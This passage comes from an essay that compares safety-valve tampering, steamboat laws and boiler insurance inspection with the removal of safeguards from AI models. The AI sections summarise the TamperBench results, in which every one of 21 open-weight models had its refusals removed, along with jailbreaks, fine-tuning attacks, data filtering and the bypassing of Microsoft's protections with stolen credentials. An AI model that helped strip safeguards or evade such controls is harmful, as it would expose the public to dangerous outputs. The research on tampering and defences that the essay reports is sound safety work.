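| Midway between the valves | 105 psi | 105 psi | 105 psi |

Grace's Guide's *1862 London Exhibition* reproduces a catalogue entry which says that any weight on the lever reduces the pressure. The last row shows that this is true of the handle, but that a weight in the middle of the bar raises the limit. Because that weight has no leverage, raising the limit from 100 to 150 psi would take 500 lb, compared with 50 lb on the 10-to-1 lever described earlier. Tightening the spring was difficult too, because a shoulder on its fastening stopped the screw at the maximum load.

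The evidence that Ramsbottom's valve reduced tampering is mostly opinion. Ramsbottom claimed only that nobody could "easily" tamper with it. When he presented it to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, several were in use, and the discussion was about how freely they released steam. The Science Museum Group's *Safety valve* calls the design "tamper proof", which is more than he claimed. A handbook, *The Locomotive Of Today*, calls it simple, effective and difficult to tamper with, and the most common type on British locomotives. The valve also opened about three times as far as the usual kind under the same excess pressure, so its popularity doesn't show that railways were worried about tampering.

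### Collars and seals

The older Salter valve, which used a spring balance at the end of a lever, was easier to abuse. *The Locomotive Of Today* describes how fitters set the spring to the maximum pressure and then put a metal collar over the screw. The engineman could still loosen the spring to release steam early, but he could not tighten it past the collar. This is a good design principle because it prevents only the dangerous adjustment. He could still hold the valve down by other means, so the handbook recommended adding a smaller, locked valve. It also noted that these other methods were "easily detected".

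Later makers enclosed the whole mechanism. *Steam Pressure Safety Valves* credits Henry Ashton with a lock-up valve for locomotives in 1871. On a typical modern spring valve, a cap covers the adjusting screw, and a wire with a lead seal holds the cap in place. Many authorities allow only an approved repairer to break the seal, reset the valve and fit a new seal carrying the repairer's mark. If an inspector finds the mark wrong or missing, someone else has probably opened the valve.

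A seal shows who last set the valve but doesn't guarantee that the setting is correct. The Hong Kong boiler mentioned earlier had intact seals on valves that opened at 30% above the permitted pressure. The rule also makes honest owners wait for a repairer, even for simple adjustments.

Seals could provide better evidence of tampering than any other device here, because inspectors can count the broken ones each year. But the count can't include tampering from before seals were introduced, or cases where someone left the seal intact and blocked the valve's outlet.

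### Weights on the developer's servers

Keeping an AI model's weights on the developer's own servers is the closest equivalent to the locked valve. Customers can't retrain the model or edit its weights. This protection comes from controlling access, so the model itself may be no harder to alter than one that anyone can download. If somebody steals the weights, the protection is permanently lost. Even without a theft, customers can still jailbreak the model, and some developers offer a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated tampering through these services. The developer also keeps control of the weights, as the French factory owner kept the key to the valve, so hosting doesn't stop a developer from weakening its own safeguards.

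### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer that publishes its weights can't control access, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attempts to remove the model's refusals and trains it so that those attempts are less likely to succeed. But Casper and colleagues state that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them "sufficiently onerous".

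*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how hard it is to tamper with a model's safeguards. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They then gave each model harmful requests and scored its answers from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They counted a modification as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

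They succeeded with all 21 models. The worst score for every model was above 0.74. Even the best of the five defences helped only a little, as the results for versions of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, show:

| Version | Highest harmfulness score after modification | MMLU-Pro score before modification |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 0.45 |
| With the CRL defence | 0.87 | About 0.45 |
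| With the TAR defence | 0.76 | About 0.18 |

TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering, lowered the harmfulness score by 0.12 but also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score roughly 0.1.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None resisted the full set of modifications while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a deliberately weakened tampering attempt. For example, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the same attempt at full strength, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence they tuned. These defences may therefore stop someone who gives up quickly.

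The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* makes the result sound broader than it is. The main test covered models with at most 8 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Some already had weak safeguards, and one scored 0.64 before it was modified. The scores also don't measure whether a model's dangerous instructions would work. But two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to modify in smaller trials, so size alone is unlikely to protect a model.

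Raising the cost of tampering is less useful for software than for boilers. Overloading a hundred boilers requires tampering with a hundred valves, but an altered model can be copied. If one person spends $10,000 removing a model's refusals and 5,000 people download the result, the cost is $2 per download. A tamper-resistant model would therefore have to withstand the most determined person willing to share an altered copy, not the average user. None of the evidence here measures whether tamper-resistant training has reduced the number of people who use altered models.

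### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training text. A refusal only stops a model from giving an answer that it may well have learned. If the model never learned the answer, removing its refusals doesn't reveal it. Somebody would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing refusals from a model that has already learned the answer.

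Developers have to filter the training data before they train a model on it. They can also try "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can reverse it. They consider filtering more robust, though it is hard to be sure that filtering has caught every harmful document in such large collections of text.

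Casper and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and a third in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. Its protection is less durable against simple behaviour, such as producing offensive text, and for some narrow scientific topics. A model might also infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones that the filter let through.

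Computer hacking is a difficult case because it relies on ordinary programming skill. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

General progress can also outweigh the effect of a filter that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's old model passes 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, and that its new model would pass 90% without filtering and 80% with it. The filter doubles the new model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, but removes only 10 of the 50 percentage points gained since the old model. People who want to misuse the new model still have a much better tool than before. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can also try to train the missing skills back in.

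### What legitimate users lose

Each kind of protection also affects people who don't intend to tamper. When developers keep their weights private, outside researchers can't examine the model closely. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best then available. Sirisha Rambhatla, a University of Waterloo professor on the *TamperBench* team, called open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the university's announcement.

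Tamper-resistant training currently seems to weaken models too much for the protection it provides. Everyone who used the TAR version of Llama would get a much less capable model, and a determined person could still make it produce harmful answers. Two of the other defences weakened Llama models even more, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and still failed to prevent the modifications.

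Data filtering usually takes less computing power, but it can remove useful knowledge. In one of the biological studies, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. In computer security, the same material often helps both attackers and defenders, so security staff who used a filtered model to test their own systems for weaknesses would probably lose some of the same help that criminals would.

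A developer can relax a hosted model's refusals for a hospital or a vetted security team, but vetting can't restore knowledge that a model never learned. The developer could train a second version on the full data for approved customers, but that version would again depend on controlling access, so the developer would have to keep the weights on its own servers.

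## Bans, penalties, licences and inquiries after accidents

Tougher designs make tampering harder, but a determined person can usually get past them. Lawmakers have therefore also tried to deter tampering by punishing it. The argument for deterrence has four premises:

1. The law defines the forbidden act clearly enough for people to know when they are committing it.
2. Somebody detects the act.
3. Investigators can trace it to a person who was responsible.
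4. A court or an official punishes that person.

An offender's chance of being punished is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose inspectors detect 30% of disabled valves, identify the culprit in half of those cases, and punish half of the culprits they identify. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of offenders are punished, which is the q in the inequality set out earlier. Doubling the success rate at any one step doubles q, but if one step never succeeds, q stays at zero however much the others improve.

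### The Steamboat Act of 1838

In July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* disaster, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. Its only rule about safety valves required the master to open the valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the steam down, or pay $200. The act did not forbid overloading the valve.

Congress had good reason to single out stops. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped with the boat while the fires kept burning.

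Detection was much weaker. When an owner applied for an inspection, a federal district judge appointed inspectors, and the owner paid each of them $5. Every six months an inspector had to certify whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act prescribed no test and no pressure limit. Langlois and colleagues describe many of these inspections as perfunctory or even fraudulent. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* adds that judges struggled to find qualified inspectors, because people who understood steamboats tended to be disqualified by a financial interest in building them.

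On paper, a crew member whose negligence killed somebody faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a civil suit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, so an injured passenger did not have to work out who had done what to the boiler. But few people sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time, and partly to owners having too little money to be worth suing.

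### The trial of Captain Farnham

*United States v. Farnham* (1853), a federal circuit court case in New York, shows how hard it was to get a conviction under the 1838 act. The Hudson River steamboat *Reindeer* (not the boat used in the later alloy tests) had exploded at Bristol dock the previous year, killing several people. Prosecutors charged the captain, Charles Farnham, with manslaughter because nobody had opened the safety valve during the stop.

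Farnham's lawyers called experienced engineers, who testified that opening the furnace doors reduced the steam faster. They also cited the inspectors' certificate, which suggested that the boiler could bear 50 psi. Judge Betts rejected both arguments. He told the jury that Congress had prescribed the valve, and that a captain could not substitute another method or leave the matter to his engineer. The 50 psi figure was only advice, because inspectors had no power to set a limit or to test a boiler under pressure.

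The rule was therefore clear and applied to a particular person. But to prove manslaughter, the prosecution also had to show that the closed valve had caused the explosion. If a hidden flaw had burst the boiler, Farnham was not guilty. The jury could not agree, and Betts discharged it.

The $200 penalty for leaving the valve shut did not require proof of what caused the explosion. A law that punishes tampering is easier to enforce than one that punishes its consequences, and it can also apply to people whose boilers never burst. But its penalties are usually lighter because nobody has been hurt yet.

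### The ban of 1852

By the time of Farnham's trial, the US Congress had passed a new law that punished tampering directly. Section 11 of the Steamboat Act of 1852 made it a crime to intentionally load or obstruct a safety valve, or to use any other means to exceed the pressure allowed by the inspectors' certificate. It also banned interfering with gauges and warning devices. An offender had to pay $200 and could go to prison for up to eighteen months.

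The ban applied to anyone "whether acting under orders or not", and to people involved indirectly, so a captain who ordered a mechanic to tie down a valve was as guilty as the mechanic. This dealt with a problem described earlier, in which the person who gains from tampering gets somebody else to do it.

The new inspection system set a numerical limit that the ban could refer to. Once a year, inspectors filled each high-pressure boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler allowed to run at 110 psi, the legal maximum, had to withstand 165 psi. The certificate recorded the load on each safety valve, and the master had to display a copy on the boat.

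Inspectors also had less reason to please owners, because they received government salaries and the act banned them from taking other fees. Besides the yearly inspection, they had to check arriving and departing boats often enough to catch anyone neglecting the law. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones. Anyone could sue to recover the penalties, so a passenger or crew member who saw a weighted valve had a financial reason to sue.

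The act applied only to passenger steamers and exempted ferries, tugs and small canal boats. Enforcement also started slowly. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most boats in its district still did not meet the requirements, months after the law took effect there. The inspectors said they were short of staff, but the magazine thought they had also been too lenient with owners.

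### Engineers' licences

The 1852 act also required engineers on passenger steamers to hold a licence. Local inspectors examined each applicant's character, habits, knowledge and experience, and issued one-year licences. Anyone who worked as an engineer without a licence, or employed someone who did, had to pay a $100 penalty.

Inspectors could summon witnesses and take away the licence of an engineer whose misconduct had endangered life. They could do both without a jury, even if nobody had died. The engineer could appeal to a supervising inspector within 30 days.

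Losing a licence could hurt an engineer far more than a $200 fine, because he could no longer work in his trade. He could not easily start again in another port, because customs officials in most districts sent each other the names of people who had lost their licences. The threat of losing it also deterred engineers who had no money to pay a fine.

In the first case under the new system, inspectors suspended two pilots after a collision, one for twenty days and the other for ten, and acquitted the two engineers, according to Scientific American's *First Decision Under the New Steamboat Law*. The inspectors said they had been lenient because the rules were new. Inspectors later used their powers against tampering too, as in the twelve New Orleans revocations that Bernhardt describes. The revocations are good evidence that officials enforced the rules against some engineers, but they don't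 show what share of offenders they caught.

The system had a gap because captains did not need a licence. After the *Ocean Spray* accident in 1858, inspectors revoked the engineer's licence but could do nothing more, according to a letter in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions*. The captain and mate were also implicated but had no licences to revoke. A court could have punished a captain for ordering someone to tamper with a valve, but that required a prosecution.

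Congress closed the gap in 1871 by extending licences to captains and other officers, and it also put the inspectors under a central service. *Boiler Wrecks* traces that reform partly to the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat whose boilers exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,700 people. The boat was grossly overcrowded and had a badly repaired boiler, but corruption and lax oversight had allowed it to keep running. Nothing in that account suggests anyone had tampered with a safety valve, but it does show that a strict law can achieve little when officials don't enforce it.

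A licence can also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Under a rule reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, an online archive, the engineer had to make a locked valve blow off steam at least once in every watch of six hours or less, and tell the inspectors if it failed. If inspectors found tampering and he had not reported a failure, he lost his licence.

The inspectors did not have to prove who had tampered with the valve. This could be unfair to an engineer whose captain had done so since the last test, but it gave him a strong reason to check the valve and report his captain. Regular testing also answers much of the Mulhouse industrialists' objection that nobody would notice if a locked valve stuck.

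### Explosions before and after 1852

Langlois and colleagues tested whether the two acts made steamboats on the western rivers safer. They used a list of explosions that Denault had compiled from ship directories and other records, along with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled each year. Multiplying their yearly explosion rates by those distances gives these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Distance travelled by passengers and crew (billion person-miles) | Explosions per billion person-miles |
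|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 1839–1844 | 48 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| 1845–1852 | 103 | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 20.8 | 2.3 |

The rate fell by about three-quarters between the last two periods. But boilers were improving anyway, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of the 1852 act. Langlois and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their factors were the year, the average age of the boats, the number of people they carried, and whether the act was in force.

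The regression implies that, other things being equal, the explosion rate fell by about 16% a year throughout the period. After 1852, the explosion rate was about 65% lower and the death rate about 83% lower than expected from the other factors. The 1838 act had no statistically significant effect, although the raw rate halved around that time.

Langlois and colleagues also projected the explosion rate if the pattern before 1852 had continued. They projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853 and 3.7 for 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years, so the act's apparent benefit shrank from 77% to 42%. This evidence suggests that the act brought a large improvement early, and that ordinary progress would have brought part of it later.

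The timing supports the view that the act made a difference. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect when they assumed the law had started in 1848 or 1850, and a significant but weaker effect when they assumed 1854 or 1856. But only 47 explosions happened in the eight years after the act, and other improvements arrived at about the same time. For example, the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was stopped, became widespread just before 1852. Langlois and colleagues accept that something other than the law could explain part of the change.

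Their picture of steady improvement before 1852 also depends on the statistical adjustments. The raw rate hardly changed between 1839–1844 and 1845–1852. The regression shows a steeper decline partly because it adjusts for boats becoming more crowded. Even the raw rate is an imperfect measure of boiler safety, because extra passengers add to the total distance passengers travel without adding any boilers.

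More importantly, the study doesn't measure tampering. The 1852 act banned overloaded valves, but it also introduced pressure tests, licences, and rules about boiler iron and water supply. Langlois and colleagues particularly credit the pressure tests, which would have removed weak boilers from service whether or not anyone had overloaded their valves. A comparison with the exempted ferries and tugs might give a better estimate of the act's total effect, but it still wouldn't show which part was responsible.

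### Federal inspection of locomotives

Inspectors' records of defects come closer to measuring tampering than counts of explosions do. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) examines the federal Bureau of Locomotive Inspection from 1912 to 1940. The bureau claimed credit for making locomotives safer, and Aldrich largely agrees about the 1920s, when he finds that it sharply reduced defects. However, a statistical model for 1923 to 1932 suggests that the gains came at a high cost, and progress stalled after 1932.

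Aldrich thinks the bureau won compliance by stressing the benefits of regulation. It also reduced what economists call agency problems, in which employees' interests differ from their employer's. For instance, a foreman might send out a faulty locomotive to avoid a delay, although the railroad would pay for any accident. An inspector's report could reveal this to the foreman's superiors. If so, some of the improvement came from better-informed managers, not only from fear of punishment.

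A fall in defects does not necessarily mean that tampering fell, because wear and poor repairs also make locomotives defective. To measure tampering, the bureau would have needed a separate count of deliberate alterations.

### British inquiries after explosions

For boilers on land, Britain relied on investigation instead of a ban. Until the 1880s the usual investigation was a coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that jurors and most witnesses did not understand boilers, and that the verdict was almost always accidental death. In 1869 an Oxford jury wanted a scientific investigation, but the coroner said he had no authority to pay for one.

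Injured workers had little chance of compensation either. Under the doctrine of common employment, a worker could not recover damages from his employer for an injury caused by a fellow worker's negligence. If a stoker weighted a valve and the explosion scalded a colleague, the owner would usually pay nothing. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

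The committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that inspection would make owners feel less responsible for safety. It recommended making the user of a burst boiler prove that the accident had been beyond his control. It also wanted an official investigation of every explosion, whether or not anyone had died.

Parliament eventually adopted only part of this plan. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required people to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, of boiler explosions and allowed the Board to hold inquiries. It did not provide for inspection or licences. Trade unions had long campaigned for licences for boiler attendants, but an attempt to add licensing to the bill failed. An act of 1890 extended the inquiries to several kinds of boiler that the first act had left out, including household boilers and those in mines.

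The unions supported the 1882 act anyway because a law of 1880 had made it easier for workers to claim damages. An inquiry could establish who had been negligent, and the injured worker could then use the 1880 law to make the employer pay.

The number of explosions did not fall immediately after the act. Bartrip's figures show 36 in both 1880 and 1881, then 42 in 1883, 37 in 1884 and 38 in 1885. Some of the later explosions might have gone unrecorded before the act made reporting compulsory. Deaths fell from 40 in 1881 to between 24 and 33 a year in 1883–1885, but they had been declining since well before the act, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s. Bartrip suggests many possible reasons for the decline, including stronger steel and better riveting.

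Official inquiries were better at explaining individual accidents. *Failures of Details of Machinery and Boilers Subjected to Steam Pressure*, a naval engineering paper, reviews several Board of Trade investigations. In some cases, people had "gagged" safety valves or screwed them down because the valves leaked or were a nuisance when they operated.

In another case, someone had tampered with the safety valve on a steam-heated vessel designed for 10 psi, setting it to open at 93 psi. The steam supply was at 60 psi, so the valve could never open. The vessel was safe while its drain let the steam escape, but it failed when someone operated it with the drain closed or blocked. Until then, the tampering would not have affected how the vessel ran.

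Inquiries could also clear people of suspicion. The same paper describes a locomotive whose boiler burst from excess pressure. The gauge had shown the high pressure, but people assumed it was wrong because the safety valves had generally worked. Although the explosion had damaged the valves, investigators found that the gaps around their guides were only about a hundredth of an inch. They concluded that the brass valves had probably jammed in their cast-iron housing in cold weather, whereas a coroner's jury might easily have blamed the crew.

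These inquiries could distinguish tampering from mechanical failure far better than the inquests had, but they began only after an explosion. They could not catch someone who gagged the safety valve on a boiler strong enough to withstand the extra pressure.

### Licence terms for AI models

Most rules against disabling AI safeguards are terms in a contract. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3.2 models, for example, forbids users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model. But OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, neither of which prohibits removing the models' refusals.

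Where a ban exists, breaches can be easier to detect than boiler tampering was, because people often advertise their altered models as "uncensored". But thousands of these models are still openly available, and the breaches that Lin and colleagues found suggest that developers rarely enforce their licence terms.

They have little to gain by doing so. Suing a hobbyist costs money and is unlikely to recover much, and the publisher may be anonymous or live abroad. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects a model's weights, which makes it harder to act against people who never agreed to the licence.

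Enforcement is easier when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can then close a customer's account without going to court, much as inspectors could revoke an engineer's licence. But a banned AI customer can often open a new account or switch to another company, whereas an engineer who lost his licence in one port could not simply get another in the next.

### Court action over stolen access

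Existing computer crime laws can help when somebody breaks into a hosted service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services, bypassed the protections and sold access to others. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to criminal investigators.

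The case shows that a company can trace at least some of the people behind such a service and disrupt it. Punishing them is harder when they live in several countries. The legal claims depended heavily on the stolen credentials and unauthorised access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals at home has not broken into anything, so those claims would not apply.

### Bans on harmful uses

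Legislators can avoid having to define a safeguard by banning what people do with a model. The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whether the person used an altered model, jailbroke an ordinary one or edited a photograph by hand.

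This makes the offence much easier to define and prove, because the image itself is evidence. Investigators still have to find out who published it, and by then the victim has suffered harm. The law also does nothing about an altered model that nobody has yet used to make such an image.

A British bill introduced in February 2025 went further by making it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Police could therefore act before anyone had used the tool. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, so it would not cover a general-purpose model merely because somebody had removed its refusals.

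### Liability for people who modify models

Another approach is to make whoever modifies a model pay for the resulting harm, but it can be difficult to decide who should be responsible, as California's Senate Bill 1047 shows. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified versions unless somebody had spent more than $10 million and a very large amount of computing power on fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so responsibility would have stayed largely with the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

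The bill would have given developers a reason to make their models harder to alter, but it would have given deployers little reason to leave the safeguards alone. *Boiler Wrecks* cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argued that the bill targeted the development of models instead of the people who misuse them. Holding those people liable has problems too, because a hobbyist who publishes an altered model may have no money to compensate anyone, much as many steamboat owners had too little money to be worth suing.

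*Boiler Wrecks* compares the bill with the 1838 steamboat act because both left officials to settle important technical details later. The comparison is fair for inspections, which had no common standard under the 1838 act. But the duty Farnham broke was specific, and the jury still could not agree. Someone injured by an altered AI model could face the same difficulty, because they may have to show that the unaltered model would have refused.

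California has since passed a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A deployer who removes a safeguard can't use that defence, but the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which is separate from the AI Act, will go further for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it liable as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

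A company that sold a chatbot with its refusals removed could be liable under these rules if the chatbot injured somebody. However, one test of a substantial modification is whether the original manufacturer had foreseen the change in its risk assessment. AI developers often foresee that people will remove refusals, so the company might be able to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

The directive also leaves out some of the most likely cases. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect many hobbyists who publish altered models. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A pensioner who lost money to a fraudster using an uncensored model would have to rely on other laws.

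## Inspection by insurers

Boiler insurers tried to find faults before anybody was hurt, whereas lawsuits and official inquiries usually begin afterwards. From 1859 they sold British owners insurance against explosion damage, along with regular visits from an engineer who looked for anything likely to cause an explosion.

The engineer examined the boiler before the insurer accepted it, and the owner had to repair serious faults before the cover began. The engineer then returned several times a year. If the owner ignored his advice, the insurer could cancel the policy or refuse to renew it. In the earlier inequality, the visits raise q, the chance that somebody notices the tampering, and losing the cover acts as the penalty F. The insurer could impose this penalty without a trial or proof of who hung the weight on the valve.

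### What an inspector could find

Fressoz reports that British insurers inspected each boiler five times a year, including the inside on one of those visits. The other visits were quicker external inspections, which an insurer quoted in American Machinist said were made "to see that gages, safety valves and all attachments" were working. The insurer was describing the death of an inspector named Shields, who had been in a Rochester boiler room for less than five minutes when the boiler exploded. Shields or another inspector had examined the inside some time earlier, and there was no warning on the day.

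The internal examination mattered most for detecting corrosion, which often took years to become dangerous. Marten describes two boilers at Aberaman that exploded together in 1864, about eight years after water from iron mines began to corrode them. At Sheffield, a leak wore part of a boiler plate down to an eighth of an inch in about 18 months. A yearly internal examination would have given an inspector at least one chance to see the damage in either case. The usual alternative, a pressure test with cold water, was less reliable. Marten knew of old boilers that had withstood twice their working pressure even though they were dangerously corroded.

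Marten was chief engineer to an insurer, so he had a commercial reason to recommend inspection. He sorted the 219 British boiler explosions of 1866 to 1870 by who could have prevented them. He attributed 62 to faults that only periodic examination could detect, 95 to bad construction or repair, and 54 to faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. He thought periodic examination would have revealed nearly all of these faults.

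Inspectors are less likely to catch an overloaded safety valve than a thin boiler plate. The plate stays thin until the inspector arrives, but an engineman can take the extra weight off the valve in seconds. If he overloads the valve on one working day in ten, an inspector who arrives unannounced has a 10% chance of catching him on each visit, and a 41% chance over five visits (1 − 0.9⁵). If he knows the dates in advance, the chance is close to zero. Inspectors are much more likely to catch an engineman who leaves the weight on all year.

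An inspector could also tell owners what their employees were doing. One inspector for Hartford, the American insurer, found sediment eight inches deep in a boiler that its engineer said he had cleaned three days before. The engineer had objected to a second examination. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, which reprints the inspector's letter, says that inspectors that month also found two engineers drunk on duty, and that both promptly lost their jobs.

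### The Manchester association and its rivals

The Manchester Steam Users' Association, the first organisation to offer regular boiler inspections, refused to sell insurance. A group of Manchester industrialists led by the engineer William Fairbairn founded it in 1854 (1855 in other accounts) after a series of explosions. The government was threatening to set standards for factory boilers, and Fairbairn told the others that they had to solve the problem themselves or accept government interference. Members received five visits a year from a qualified engineer and advice on burning less coal.

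Fairbairn feared that promising payment after an explosion would create moral hazard, so the association aimed to remove the risk and left owners to bear the cost of any explosion that still happened.

Few owners wanted inspection on those terms. Fressoz calls the association a failure because it had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its care at any time in the 1860s. In 1859 its chief engineer left and set up the Steam Boiler Insurance Company with a London insurer. The new company offered inspection and insurance together, and by 1865 it covered more than 10,000 boilers. Rivals followed, including the Midland company (Marten's employer) in 1862 and the National in 1864. By the 1880s insurers covered about half the boilers in Britain.

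The new company still spent most of its effort on prevention. It charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and 3 shillings for insurance, so inspection made up 85% of the price. With 10,000 boilers, the insurance charge would have brought in £1,500 a year. If two boilers exploded in a typical year, the company could pay up to £750 for each before losing money on the insurance. If six exploded, it could pay only £250 for each.

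Inspection probably did not pay for itself through smaller claims alone. The company charged £8,500 to inspect 10,000 boilers. If inspection prevented five explosions a year among them, each prevented explosion would have had to save the company £1,700 to cover that charge. Owners must have been willing to pay for the visits for other reasons, such as fewer breakdowns.

The idea reached the United States through the Polytechnic Club, which several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed in 1857 to discuss science. According to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, members concluded that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection, and would guarantee the quality of the inspection because the insurer would have to pay if its inspector missed something. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and looked after about 2,500 boilers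 by early 1869.

### Whether insurance made owners careless

In the earlier example, an owner who bore the whole loss had no reason to overload the valve, because he expected to lose $10,000 and gain only $2,000. If an insurer agreed to pay 90% of the loss, his expected loss would fall to $1,000 and overloading the valve would leave him $1,000 better off, so Fairbairn's objection is correct for this owner.

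Inspection can restore the deterrent. If the inspector has a 50% chance of catching the owner, losing the cover has to cost the owner more than $2,000 to deter him. Inspection can also restrain an owner who bears only 5% of the loss and would have overloaded the valve even without insurance, so in his case a policy with good inspection is safer than no policy.

Early American policies also left owners with a good deal to lose. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Fitch gives the example of a factory with two boilers, which might have had $750 of cover on each boiler and $2,500 on its machinery and buildings, a total of $4,000. A bad explosion could cost far more. One at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 killed 58 people and, with the fire that followed, destroyed about $250,000 of property. By the time Fitch wrote, in about 1916, a single policy could provide several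 hundred thousand dollars and also cover deaths and injuries. Insurers had to rely more on inspection as the owner's share of the loss shrank.

An insurer's pricing could also encourage tampering. British companies charged mainly according to a boiler's age, which an engineman could not change. Hartford at first charged more for higher pressures. The factory in Fitch's example paid $40 a year at 80 psi, and its premium could rise to $60 as the permitted pressure rose. Owners could run a strong enough boiler at higher pressure with the insurer's permission, but the higher premium gave them a reason to declare a low pressure and then overload the valve. In the early 1880s, pressure stopped having much effect on Hartford's prices.

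### Explosions among inspected and uninspected boilers

In the 1860s, according to Fressoz, about two in every 10,000 boilers inspected by British insurers exploded each year, compared with about six in every 10,000 British boilers overall. The overall figure includes the inspected boilers, so the rate among the rest was higher. It would have been about 6.7 per 10,000 if insurers and the Manchester association looked after 15% of the boilers.

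The figure for inspected boilers is based on few explosions. A company with 10,000 boilers could expect two a year, and could easily have none in one year and four in the next. The total number of British boilers is also uncertain, because nobody took a census.

Selection effects are a bigger problem. Careful owners may have been more likely to pay for inspection, and they would have had fewer explosions even without it. Insurers also turned away boilers whose owners would not repair them. Hartford's inspectors condemned four boilers in February 1869 alone, and Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that the company insured no boiler until it was in good repair.

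Cancelling policies can make inspection look effective even when it prevents no explosions. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers and expects three explosions a year. It drops 50 dangerous boilers whose owners refuse to repair them, each with a 2% chance of exploding that year. The insurer now expects two explosions among the boilers it covers, but the total expected is still three, because one has moved to the uninsured group.

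Selection could also work the other way, because owners who knew their boilers were weak had more reason to want insurance. This would make inspection look less effective than it was. Higher premiums for older boilers would have discouraged some of these owners, and the examination before cover began should have identified many of the remaining weak boilers.

The spread of insurance provides a rough test of whether inspection prevented explosions. If inspection made no difference and careful owners were just the ones who signed up, the national explosion rate should have stayed at about six per 10,000 as coverage spread. If inspection cut the rate from 6.7 to 2, the national rate should have fallen to about 4.4 once insurers covered half the boilers.

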